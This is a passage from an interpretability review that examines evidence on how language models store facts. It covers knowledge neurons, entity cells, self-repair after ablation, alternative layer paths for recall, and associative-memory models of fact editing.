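Dai and colleagues kept only the neurons that most wordings of a fact have in common, so they discarded any that matter for one wording alone. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) ran a separate search for each wording and measured the overlap. Their consistency score is the fraction of the neurons found that came up for more than one wording. In Llama 3 8B, 77% of facts had low consistency under each of three search methods. For these facts, about 3% of the neurons came up for more than one wording, and even for the facts classed as consistent, the figure was below 20%.

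They then erased facts by setting the weights of the neurons they had found to zero. Erasing the neurons for one wording of a low-consistency fact scored 0.34 on that wording and 0.04 on the others, where a higher score means more successful erasure. Erasing the neurons for all the wordings raised the score on the other wordings to 0.40, but it did widespread damage to the model, roughly doubling its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text.

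Chen and colleagues concluded that knowledge neurons correspond to the question rather than the fact. But the fact could also be stored in one place in earlier layers and passed to different neurons depending on how the question needs to be completed. The results are evidence against these particular neurons being the store, but they don't rule out a compact store elsewhere. The effect of an edit can also depend on wording. After Niu and colleagues used ROME to make GPT-2 XL recommend a lawyer for "my toothache", the model still recommended a dentist for "my tooth pain".

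A more radical interpretation is that knowledge neurons do not hold facts at all. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) ranked the neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small for each of 20 factual prompts. Eight neurons were each in the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, whether the answer was "Paris", "Jupiter" or "Au". Setting the top 20 to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. Balogh argued that these neurons adjust predictions in general, often towards words such as "the", and that attention supplies the fact.

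This explanation fits the last layer of GPT-2 Small better than BERT. If BERT's knowledge neurons were general-purpose, facts with different relations would share many of them, but they share almost none. The rise in probability is also odd, because by the formula above, zeroing any single neuron with a positive score should lower the probability. Either the twenty neurons interact, or Balogh computed or ranked the scores differently. Balogh left open whether BERT's neurons store facts.

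Some of BERT's knowledge neurons seem to be tied to a relation, such as birthplace, rather than to a single fact. Dai and colleagues took the 20 neurons that came up most often for facts about birthplaces and set their output vectors to zero. This raised BERT's perplexity by 106.6% on birthplaces but only 1.1% on other relations. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) describes similar neurons in newer models. Deactivating more of a relation's neurons impaired recall of more of its facts, though some of the neurons were shared with other relations. Such a neuron can help a model recall a person's birthplace without storing anything about that person.

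### One neuron for Barack Obama

*Knowledge Neurons* looked mainly at what happens where the model gives its answer, while *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) looks at what happens at the name. It tested whether language models have something similar to "grandmother cells", single neurons that each represent one person or thing. Neuroscientists have long debated whether the brain has such cells. The study's researchers call the language model version "entity cells".

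They gave the model short phrases about one entity, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. They converted each activation to a value $z$, the number of standard deviations by which it differed from the neuron's average on 399 unrelated prompts. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, each neuron's stability score is

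$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

A neuron scores highly if it responds strongly to the name regardless of which attribute the phrase mentions. The highest-scoring neuron in the whole network becomes the candidate cell.

One study searched seven models for neurons that stand for individual entities, testing 200 popular people, places, films and other entities. The clearest results came from Qwen2.5-7B, where 99% of the top neurons were in layers 0 to 5 of the model's 28 layers. The two exceptions were for "Power" and "Saw", which are also ordinary words.

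To test whether recall depends on these neurons, they multiplied a neuron's activation by a factor lowered in steps from 1 to −3. They measured recall on a scale where 1 is the unmodified model, and used prompts with unfamiliar names to set a baseline for not knowing the entity. Multiplying the activation of the Barack Obama neuron by −3 reduced recall about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, but recall about Donald Trump only to 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a test for this kind of selective loss. The candidates for George Washington, China and Mark Twain failed, so even a famous entity did not always have a neuron that passed.

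They also tried to recover facts without the name. In a question such as "Who is the spouse of X?", they replaced the vector at "X" with an average over many entities, then activated the neuron for the original entity, such as Obama. They counted an answer as correct if its first token was among the model's top five. With the real names in place, the model answered 109 of 262 questions correctly. Activating the right neuron restored 63.3% of those 109 answers, compared with 1.8% for the average vector alone and 1.8% for another entity's neuron. Using one neuron worked almost as well as using several, with 41 of 79 entities passing with one and 42 with several.

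The neurons also respond to different written forms of an entity's name. Most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron. "FBI" and its full form also shared a neuron, as did the name of Paris in several scripts. These neurons therefore do not depend on one particular string of tokens.

However, some entities share a top neuron, so that neuron doesn't stand for one entity alone. Japan shares its top neuron with the Empire of Japan, Madrid with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy with Helen of Troy. The names in each pair end in the same word, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Mexico and New Mexico have different top neurons.

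### How much the interventions prove

Setting a cell's activation to zero removes its contribution, while multiplying the activation by −3 subtracts four times that contribution from the normal run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Obama cell supplies one point of evidence that the name refers to Obama and other neurons supply three more. Zeroing the cell would leave three of the four points, but multiplying it by −3 would leave none. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* describes the result as evidence that the cells are necessary. The large loss at −3 does show that the cell writes in a direction specific to Obama, since recall about Trump barely changed, but it doesn't show that the model would fail to recall facts about Obama without the cell.

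Injection has a similar weakness. The researchers tried nine strengths for each entity and reported the best result. At strength 1, the cell takes the value it has when the real name is present, and at strength 200 it is 200 times as far from its average. Success at high strength shows that the cell can steer the model to the right entity, but its ordinary activity might not be enough to do so. Picking the best of nine strengths can't explain most of the gap between 63.3% and 1.8%, though. If another entity's cell had a 1.8% chance of success at each strength, nine attempts would give it at most about a 16% chance.

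The search for the cells is also noisy. The study used only two prompts per entity for localization, so a neuron can score high just because its two $z$ values happen to be close together. A neuron with $z$ values of 2.000 and 2.001 scores about 8,000, while one with values of 20 and 22 scores 441. This could explain some of the 69 candidates that failed the ablation test, and the search may have missed a better cell for some entities.

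The effects were much weaker outside Qwen2.5. The version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to follow instructions kept the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities, which is unsurprising because it starts from the same weights. In Qwen3-8B, the top neurons were again in early layers, but only 42 entities passed the checks for the injection test. Four models from other families did worse:

| Model | Entities whose recall fell selectively, out of 200 | Entities among these that injection restored |
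|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

Injection counts as successful here if it restores the right answer to at least 30% of its normal probability and clearly beats the controls. In OLMo, suppressing the target entity's neuron also damaged recall of the control entity. These models may identify entities with groups of neurons, which a search for the single best neuron would miss.

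All 200 entities are also popular, and coverage was higher for the more popular among them. A name like Obama appears in a vast number of contexts during training, which may make a dedicated neuron useful. Most of the people and places a model has learned about are much less famous, and the study provides little evidence about them.

### Locating an entity and locating a fact

Even a neuron that responded to only one entity would not show where any particular fact about that entity is stored. The Obama cell responds to his name whether the phrase concerns his origin or his role, and suppressing it weakens recall about him in general. In the earlier comparison to a computer disk, the cell is like the index entry for a folder. Deleting that entry makes every file in the folder hard to reach but leaves their contents elsewhere on the disk. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* describes the cells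 as giving access to "distributed factual circuits".

The searches differ in what they hold constant. Dai and colleagues kept the fact and changed the wording. The search for relation-specific neurons kept the relation and changed the entity, and the search for entity cells kept the entity and changed the attribute. The stability score used to find entity cells would reject a neuron that responded only to Obama's birthplace, because its activation would vary too much across phrases. Finding entity cells therefore does not settle whether individual facts have their own neurons.

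The cell could still contain the facts. When it is active, it adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, and that vector could be a sum of directions for Obama's spouse, birthplace, party and so on. Later attention heads would then only have to pick out the right one. One neuron would hold many facts, much as one embedding does in the small transformers that Ravfogel and colleagues trained. The injection test can't rule this out, because the layers above the cell could have either looked up the facts or read them from the cell's vector.

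Recall usually took several layers in Pythia and in the models that Hochman and colleagues studied, which favors the view that the cell only starts the lookup. Neither result comes from Qwen2.5-7B, where the entity cells are clearest. To test the two explanations in that model, researchers would need to activate a cell while preventing the later MLP layers from adding anything at the name.

The difference matters most for changing a single fact. Suppressing an entity cell is more like forgetting everything about an entity than forgetting one fact, and turning the Obama cell up or down can't change his spouse while leaving his birthplace alone. To attempt such a change in a single case study, the researchers trained a whole vector to add at the cell's layer. The training rewarded making the model name a different spouse and penalized disturbing six other facts, such as his birthplace and political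 party.

Not every model seems to have a dominant neuron for each famous name. A strong Michael Jordan neuron in layers 2 to 6 of Pythia would have affected all nine facts that the Google DeepMind team tested, and the correlations between them would have been higher. The neuron could be in layer 0 or 1, where many of Qwen's entity neurons are, because the test did not cover those layers. If it is not, Pythia recognizes Jordan through many neurons at once.

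## Evidence of redundancy from removing and bypassing parts

After Dai and colleagues switched off the neurons they had identified for a fact, BERT still gave the right answer more than two thirds of the probability it had before. Researchers often describe results like this as redundancy, but they can have at least three causes. Several parts may each add something to the right answer, so that losing one weakens the answer without changing it. Later parts may make up for some of the loss by behaving differently when an earlier one is missing. The model may also be able to compute the fact through other layers when an experimenter bypasses the usual ones. Different experiments test each possibility, and only some of the results show that a model has a spare way of supplying a fact.

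### Contributions that add up

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) examined how a model assembles the answer at the last token of a prompt. They wrote 106 prompts about ten relations, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", and worked mainly with Pythia 2.8B, the model the Google DeepMind team used to study athletes. Their method, direct logit attribution, measures how much each attention head and MLP layer contributes to the logit for a token such as "Italy". A logit is the score the model gives a possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. The contributions can be separated because the residual stream is a sum and, apart from a rescaling step, the logits depend linearly on its final vector. A head's output is also a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to, so they could split its contribution between the words of the subject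 and the words of the relation.

They found four mechanisms that help the model complete "The Colosseum is in the country of" with "Italy". Subject heads attend to the name and raise the scores of words connected with the Colosseum, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Relation heads attend to "is in the country of" and raise the scores of many countries, including Italy and Spain. Mixed heads do both, and the MLP layers at the last token raise the scores of countries in general. All four raise the score of "Italy", so it can get the highest total even if some of them would not have ranked it first on their own.

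Head 15 in layer 22, a mixed head, shows the same thing on a small scale. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the name contributes 0.40 to the logit for "basketball" and 0.35 to the logit for "football". The relation words contribute 1.03 to "basketball" but 1.08 to "games". Together, the name and relation words give "basketball" 1.43 and "games" 1.35. Most of the support for "basketball" comes from the relation words, but the name's contribution puts it first.

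To measure how much each mechanism matters, Chughtai and colleagues cut its direct path to the logits but kept its effect on later components. The probabilities below are typical values calculated from the average losses they reported. The shares of the logit cover all their prompts and exclude several components that lower the right answer's logit.

| Mechanism removed | Its share of the right answer's logit | Probability of the right sport | Probability of the right country |
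|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51% | 60% |
| Subject heads | 18% | 45% | 17% |
| Relation heads | 24% | 9% | 2% |
| Mixed heads | 27% | 5% | 9% |
| MLP layers | 30% | 2% | 21% |

Most of these losses are large, whereas removing a redundant part should cause little loss. Chughtai and colleagues illustrate the idea with a model that classifies numbers by whether they are divisible by six. One circuit adds a point if the number is divisible by two, another adds a point if it is divisible by three, and a fixed penalty subtracts 1.5. The number 12 scores 0.5, so the model classifies it as divisible by six. Removing either circuit would lower the score to −0.5, and the model would misclassify it. Their definition of an additive mechanism also excludes duplicates, such as two identical heads, because the contributions must differ in which answers they favor.

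Much of the support for the right answer also doesn't depend on the individual fact. Relation heads and MLP layers together supply 54% of the logit, and they raise the logit for basketball whether the prompt names Michael Jordan or Roger Federer. When Chughtai and colleagues replaced the output of the five most important relation heads with their output for a different athlete, the model did no worse on average. These parts help the model answer with a sport, but they don't store which sport Jordan plays.

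The model has some redundancy in how it uses the name. Three subject heads favor "basketball" when they read Jordan's vector. Cutting the direct paths of all the subject heads lowers the probability of the right sport only from 51% to 45%, presumably because mixed heads still extract it. But these heads depend on the same vector at the name, and they would have nothing to retrieve if the early layers had not put "basketball" there. The number of heads that read a fact is therefore weak evidence of how many times the weights store it.

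In a larger model, copies of a fact can also appear at other positions. One head in Pythia 6.9B attends only to the relation words, but its output favors basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham. When Chughtai and colleagues blocked attention from the relation words to the name, the head's output favored the same sports for every athlete. Earlier heads had evidently copied information about the athlete to the relation words, where this head could use it.

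### Later layers that make up for a missing one

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured each layer's contribution in two ways, using 1,209 factual prompts and a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. A layer's direct effect is its share of the logit of the model's top answer, calculated as in direct logit attribution. Its total effect is how far that logit falls when the experimenter replaces the layer's output with its output for another prompt and reruns all the later layers with that change.

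For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than the direct effect of losing that layer's own contribution. The total effect would be expected to be at least as large, since removing a layer may also disrupt later layers that depend on it. In one example, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer after the output of attention layer 18 was removed. This compensation is called the Hydra effect. It was strongest when middle layers were removed, where changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

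Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, used a similar measure for single attention heads:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit when the experimenter removes the head, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head normally adds 0.5 directly and the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Measured by ablation alone, the head's contribution would be 0.2, less than half of its normal direct effect.

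When later layers compensate for 70% of an ablated layer's direct contribution, ablation measures only the remaining 30%. It can also rank layers in the wrong order, because compensation varies from layer to layer. If a layer adds one point and later layers restore 0.7 when it is ablated, it looks less important than a layer that adds half a point with no compensation. Chughtai and colleagues therefore cut only the direct paths, so that later components cannot compensate.

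### Compensation without a backup

Some of this compensation comes from another layer taking over, as when attention layer 20 replaces layer 18. Some occurs because layers that normally lower the answer's logit do so less. McGrath and colleagues found this in late MLP layers, which often lower the logit of the leading answer but lower it less when the attention layer promoting that answer is missing. In a schematic example from Rushing and Nanda, one component adds $x$ to a logit, and a later component responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Removing the earlier component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. The formula gives a self-repair of $0.7x$, although no other component has supplied the answer. In this case $0.3x$ fairly measures the component's net effect in an ordinary run, and the direct effect of $x$ overstates it.

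When McGrath and colleagues removed early layers of the Chinchilla model, later attention layers contributed considerably more to the response than when they removed higher layers. When they removed layer 23, almost the entire response came from MLP layers that were suppressing the model's answer less. The 70% figure therefore doesn't measure how much of a fact the model's backups can supply.

Layers also partly cancel one another's output in intact models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the vectors that neighboring layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, these vectors pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two vectors are equally long, the later layer undoes about a fifth of what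 the earlier one added. The later layer also corrected more when the earlier layer contributed more. Removing the earlier layer should therefore reduce the later layer's correction, which an experimenter would record as self-repair. This can't explain every case, because Rushing and Nanda also found self-repair in GPT-2, where neighboring layers show no such pattern.

A further source of compensation involves no head or neuron at all. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final vector by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually makes the vector shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. If $S$ is the divisor before the removal and $S'$ the divisor after it, and no later component responds, then

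$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to a logit of 15 and removing it shrinks the divisor so that $S/S' = 1.02$, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. This is almost the same result as in the earlier example, but here the drop is smaller than 0.5 only because the scale changed by 2%. Rushing and Nanda estimated that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they treated this figure as rough. How much rescaling matters also depends on how the head is removed. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the divisor shrank 91% of the time when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text and 100% of the time when they set it to zero.

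### Why later parts respond at all

It is odd that models can cope with losing a layer, since they never lose one in ordinary use. The Chinchilla model showed the Hydra effect even though it was trained without dropout, which can teach networks to cope by switching off random parts during training so that they can't rely on any one part. McGrath and colleagues conjectured that training might occasionally break a component by accident, which would favor networks that can tolerate the loss.

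Rushing and Nanda discuss another explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, the residual stream holds a provisional answer, and each layer acts to reduce the error that remains in it. Several heads can make the same correction, and the first to make it also leaves a signal that it has been made. If an experimenter removes that head, the signal is missing and a later head makes the correction instead. The later heads would then be ordinary heads that have little effect when there is no error left for them to correct, rather than dedicated backups.

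Some of Rushing and Nanda's evidence fits this hypothesis. When they added a head's output back into its own input, certain heads produced less of that output, as if it were no longer needed. Heads that earlier researchers had classed as backups for copying names also copied names in ordinary text when no part of the model had been removed. But some basic heads, such as those that continue a repeated pattern, did not seem to have replacements. Rushing and Nanda offered the hypothesis as speculation and warned that some self-repair may be a side effect of putting the model into a state that no real text would produce.

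Their measurements also give little support to the idea that each part has a reliable backup. They tested heads on ordinary text and found that self-repair varied widely between tokens, sometimes overcompensating so much that the prediction improved. For one head in Pythia-160M, they took the tokens where self-repair was strongest and listed the ten neurons that compensated most on each. No neuron was in the top ten for more than 16% of those tokens.

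These results are mostly about retrieval. McGrath and colleagues removed layers at the last token of the prompt, where attention collects information from the name. If one attention layer fails to retrieve "baseball" from the name Honus Wagner and a second layer retrieves it instead, the model has a backup way to read the vector at the name. It may still have only one set of weights that puts "baseball" in that vector.

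### Neurons that can stand in for each other

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, looked for redundancy among knowledge neurons, the neurons that seem to store facts. They describe a fact with ten such neurons. Switching off neurons 1 and 2 has no significant effect on the answer, and neither does switching off neurons 3, 4 and 5, but switching off all five substantially lowers the answer's probability. They concluded that both sets store the fact and called such neurons degenerate, a term biologists use for different structures that can do the same job. Unlike a simple backup copy, a degenerate neuron may also help store other facts, so deleting it could damage those facts while leaving this one intact.

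Testing every combination of neurons would have taken far too long, so the researchers searched only for pairs in which each neuron had little effect alone but both had a large effect together. They reported such pairs in multilingual versions of BERT and GPT, and also in ordinary BERT and GPT-2, so the explanation can't simply be that a multilingual model stores each fact once per language.

In a follow-up, *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) suppressed neurons in GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. Suppressing both neurons in the pairs that the earlier method found in GPT-2 lowered it by an average of only 0.9%. They then allowed groups of any size, formed from strongly connected neurons. In GPT-2, suppressing some of a fact's groups lowered the probability by an average of 9.3%, and suppressing all of them lowered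 it by 55.6%.

Removing parts whose contributions merely add up can produce nearly the same results as removing redundant stores of a fact, any one of which is enough, because probability is not proportional to the logit. Suppose a model is choosing between two answers and the right one's logit is four points higher, with two points coming from each of two neurons. The right answer's probability is 98%. Removing one neuron cuts the lead to two points and the probability to 88%, a relative fall of 10%. Removing both cuts the lead to zero and the probability to 50%, a relative fall of 49%, even though neither neuron has compensated for the loss of the other or changed its behavior.

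Facts with more than two groups are a better test. If the effects of five groups added up, the probability of the right answer should usually start to fall steeply before the last group is gone. Chen and colleagues reported a sharp turn only at the last group, which is what true substitutes would produce. However, they kept only groups that gave the right answer a probability of at least 0.3 when active, which favors this pattern. Their measurements also need caution, because one result for Llama 2 is a 125.5% fall in probability, and their formula doesn't allow a fall of more than 100%. Together, the two studies show that some facts survive the loss of many of their knowledge neurons, but they are weak evidence that the remaining neurons hold a complete second copy.

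### Other routes through the layers

Hochman and colleagues looked for redundancy at the name, where the standard account places the lookup. They wanted to find a small set of layers that is enough to turn a name into something the model can answer from. They used 2,000 prompts in each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). Every prompt had a single-token answer that the model got right.

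The method has two operations. One of them, locking, finds the layer after which processing of the name can stop. To stop processing the name in "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the experimenter takes the vectors at the name after some layer and feeds them unchanged into every later layer. The path ends at the earliest layer after which the vectors can be locked with the model still answering "German".

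Isolating identifies the earlier layers the model can do without. The experimenter picks a few layers and passes the name through only those, feeding each one's output directly into the next. The layers in between receive vectors from a prompt with a different answer, such as "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is". If the model still outputs "German", the skipped layers were not needed, and if it outputs "English", at least one of them was. The search starts from the name's embedding and always makes the longest jump that preserves the answer. In Hochman and colleagues' illustration, locking succeeds at layer 9. A jump from the embedding to layer 5 fails but a jump to layer 4 works, and from there the search can jump to layer 8.

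They called the result the primary path. To look for an alternative, they repeated the search without requiring the path to end by the layer that locking had identified. They found a different path for 80.1% of the prompts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen.

| | Llama, primary | Llama, alternative | Qwen, primary | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average path length, counting the embedding | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
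| Average last layer | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |
| Average skip, in layers | 0.7 | 6.46 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| Paths whose final vector is not enough by itself | 44.5% | 76.6% | 56.1% | 76.9% |
| Paths that must also pass information to later words on the way | 50.1% | 80.6% | 63.8% | 82.4% |

They also joined the beginning of a primary path to the end of the alternative path for the same prompt. At least one such hybrid worked for 35.4% of the prompts in Llama and 32.8% in Qwen. This suggests that some layers can substitute for each other, and that a single layer on one path may correspond to several on another.

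The paper's title describes factual retrieval as "redundant, distributed and non-contiguous". "Non-contiguous" is an overstatement for Llama, because only 33.1% of its primary paths skip any layer. In the rest, Llama processes the name through every layer from the bottom until the answer is available, usually within the first fifth of the network. The gaps are also small on average. Layer numbers start at 0, so a path that ends at the average final layer, 4.61, has at most 6.61 steps including the embedding, and the average path uses 5.91. The description fits Qwen better, since 78.6% of its primary paths skip at least one layer.

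Factual recall is distributed in the sense that recalling most facts requires several layers, but not every one of those layers necessarily stores part of the fact. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that a layer on the path may instead prepare the vector for a later lookup or convert the result into a form that attention can use.

The evidence for redundancy is stronger, but the figure of about 80% needs interpretation. A path counts as an alternative if it differs from the primary path at all, so the two may share layers. On average the alternatives end nine or ten layers deeper, so most probably differ by much more than one layer. The alternative paths are also less self-contained. When the researchers gave the later layers only the final vector from the path and replaced everything before it, Llama gave the wrong answer for 44.5% of primary paths and 76.6% of alternative ones. Four fifths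 of the alternative paths also relied on some layer passing information from the name to later words. The two kinds of path lead to the same answer, but they often produce different internal states at the name, and some of the recall on the alternative path may happen outside the name.

The existence of alternative paths is a more robust result than their depth, which depends partly on the method. In a second version of the search, the skipped layers received the current path's vector instead of one about another person. Path lengths barely changed, but Llama's alternative paths ended at layer 17.73 on average, almost four layers deeper than before. Hochman and colleagues suggest that the conflicting information about another person in the first version forces the model to determine the answer earlier.

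A search that always makes the longest jump will miss many other combinations of layers, so they regard their count of alternatives as a lower bound. Preferring long jumps also biases the search towards deeper layers, so the paths it finds are not necessarily the ones the model would use if it lost its early layers.

It is also unknown whether the model uses the alternative paths when it reads ordinary text. The search can feed a name's raw embedding directly into a late layer, which never happens in normal use. The later layers may add the same fact again in every run, or they may hold leftovers from training that have no effect without an intervention. Locking shows only that the model can usually answer without further processing of the name after the early layers. It doesn't show that the later layers contribute nothing when nothing is locked.

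Hochman and colleagues also use their results to explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers other than those identified by tracing. They argue that an edit can interrupt any of the steps that recall needs. This is plausible for early layers but less so for the deep layers where ROME also worked, because no layer beyond the end of the primary path is necessary at the name. Recall may finish later in GPT-J than in Llama, but an edit near the top of the network is more likely to override an answer the model has already retrieved than to interrupt recall.

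## Evidence from memories built so that every stored fact is known

A successful edit in a deep layer of GPT-J has more than one possible explanation, because nobody knows how GPT-J stored the fact. Several researchers have avoided this problem by setting a memory's weights themselves or by training small networks on facts they invented. They can then check whether one fact can be changed without changing others that share its weights.

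### Two facts in two weights

The simplest of these memories is a single matrix. Each fact has a key vector $\mathbf{k}_i$, which stands for the question, and a value $\mathbf{v}_i$, which stands for the answer. The matrix is the sum of their products:

$$W = \sum_i \mathbf{v}_i\,\mathbf{k}_i^{\top}$$

Multiplying $W$ by a key returns roughly the value stored with that key. This design is called a linear associative memory, and *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) traces it back to 1972. ROME treats the second matrix of an MLP layer as a memory of this kind.

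Suppose the memory stores "Dogs have fur" as true (1) under an invented key, (1, 0), and "Fish have legs" as false (−1) under another, (0.6, 0.8). The matrix is (1, 0) − (0.6, 0.8) = (0.4, −0.8), which returns 0.4 for the dog sentence and −0.4 for the fish sentence. Both signs are right, but both outputs are smaller in magnitude than the stored values because the keys overlap. In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) call the part of an output that comes from the fact's own term the signal and the part from other facts the cross-talk. For the dog sentence, the signal is 1 and the cross-talk is −0.6.

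Someone who wants the memory to stop treating the dog sentence as true could try either of these changes:

| Change | New weights | Dogs have fur | Fish have legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.4, −0.8) | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Subtract the dog term, (1, 0) | (−0.6, −0.8) | −0.6 | −1 |
| Add (−1.4, 1.05) | (−1, 0.25) | −1 | −0.4 |

Subtracting the term that stored the dog sentence also moves the output for the fish sentence from −0.4 to −1. The memory now outputs "false" for the dog sentence, which it no longer stores, only because the dog key resembles the fish key.

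Adding (−1.4, 1.05) changes only the dog answer. It adds −1.4 to the output for the dog sentence and nothing to the output for the fish sentence, because it is at right angles to the fish key. ROME's formula gives the same vector if its matrix $C$ summarizes just these two keys. Such a change exists for any fact whose key is not a weighted sum of the other facts' keys. If that is true of every fact, the keys are linearly independent, and each fact can be changed without changing the others.

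In this example, the dog sentence depends on only one of the two weights because the chosen numbers happen to put a zero in the dog key. Rotating both keys by the same angle gives (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.28, 0.96), which overlap just as much, but now both sentences depend on both weights. If the weights are rotated by the same angle, the outputs stay the same, and an edit rotated the same way still changes only one fact. Two facts can therefore share every weight and still be edited separately.

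*Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) reaches a stricter conclusion. It derives an interference term for repeated edits to a language model and argues that editing without side effects is possible only if the representations of different facts are orthogonal. The example shows that this isn't true of associative memories in general, because it can be edited exactly even though its keys overlap heavily. But an exact edit requires knowing the other keys, and nobody has a full list of them for a language model. The edit also gets larger as the keys get closer. If the overlap were 0.99 instead of 0.6, the vector to add would be about four times as long, and a slightly different wording of either sentence could get a very different answer.

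The same edit would have worked on weights that stored nothing. The network could add the output of a second matrix, all zeros, to that of $W$. Adding (−1.4, 1.05) to the zeros would then make the total for the dog sentence −1 and leave the total for the fish sentence at −0.4, although the second matrix had contributed nothing to either answer. ROME's success at so many layers is therefore weak evidence of which layers stored the original facts.

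It is also impossible to tell from the numbers (0.4, −0.8) which terms were added to produce them, because the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) with the values 0.4 and −0.8 give the same matrix. Garcia and colleagues prove that the output of a whole MLP layer is exactly a weighted sum over its stored examples, once the weighting corrects for how much the examples' neuron activations overlap. Their proof uses only the layer's outputs on those examples and requires that the activations span the whole layer. Inputs that the network never saw in training could meet this requirement equally well, so the same weights can be written as a sum over many different lists of "facts".

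Rewriting a fact and adding a new one that cancels it produce the same numbers within a single matrix, so Nanda's distinction between the two applies only across layers.

### More facts than dimensions

At most $d$ keys of $d$ numbers each can be linearly independent, but a memory can hold far more than $d$ facts. According to *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026), the largest number of facts $p$ that a $d \times d$ matrix can store satisfies $p \log p \approx d^2/2$ when $d$ is large. For $d = 1{,}000$, that is about 46,000 facts. When a memory holds far more than $d$ facts, an edit that changes the output for one key usually has to change the output for some others, for the same reason that "Dogs have fur" was hard to isolate in Network A.

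However, recall requires only that the right answer scores higher than every other answer, even if the output is not exact. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) studies the matrix $W$ above with keys and values that point in random directions. It proves that $W$ almost certainly recalls every fact as long as no two facts have the same answer and the number of facts is below roughly $d^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The limit is only $d$ with orthogonal keys, so allowing a little overlap between keys greatly increases the number of facts the memory can hold.

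Their theorem implies, though they do not draw this conclusion, that stored facts can be edited separately even when they far outnumber the dimensions. If one answer in a list that the theorem covers is changed to something that no other fact uses, the theorem covers the new list too. The matrices for the two lists differ in a single term, so swapping that term changes one answer and almost certainly leaves all the others correct. The other outputs shift only slightly, because two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.03. The swap requires knowing the old term, which an editor of a real model has to estimate.

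Nichani and colleagues extended the construction to an MLP layer. The keys of the neurons, in the sense of the vectors they respond to, are random. Each neuron's value vector is a sum over all the facts, in which each fact's answer counts according to how that neuron responds to its question. No neuron belongs to any one fact. With enough neurons, the layer's output is approximately

$$\sum_{j} \mathbf{v}_j\,(\mathbf{k}_j \cdot \mathbf{k})^{p}$$

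where $\mathbf{k}$ is the question and $p$ is a whole number that the designer chooses. Raising the overlaps to a power suppresses cross-talk. With $p = 3$, for instance, an overlap of 0.1 becomes 0.001, while a perfect match stays at 1. The formula is still a sum with one term per fact, so a designer can replace one term by adjusting every neuron's value vector a little. In the vocabulary of van Gelder, these facts are both extended and superposed, and they can still change one at a time.

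### The same facts in different places

Nichani and colleagues then put such memories inside a one-layer transformer. Each input contains one subject and one relation among meaningless tokens, and the model has to produce the matching answer. Different relations have separate sets of possible answers, as with presidents and capitals. Nichani and colleagues proved that the model can answer every question if it has either enough attention weights or enough MLP weights for the number of facts.

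If the MLP stores the facts, attention only has to find the subject and the relation and add their vectors. The MLP then uses the sum to look up the answer. If attention stores the facts, it maps the subject to a blend of every stored fact about that subject, and the relation to a blend of all its possible answers. Only the right answer is in both blends, so it scores highest when they are added. Chughtai and colleagues found subject heads and relation heads in Pythia that combine in much this way.

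Trained models behaved as the proof predicts. On 1,024 facts (32 subjects with 32 relations each), models with fewer MLP weights and more attention weights still got nearly every answer right, as long as attention had enough capacity to pick out the relevant tokens. This shows that a model doesn't have to store these facts in one particular type of component. The experiment doesn't show how a large model divides facts between components, and Nichani and colleagues leave open whether larger models use similar memories.

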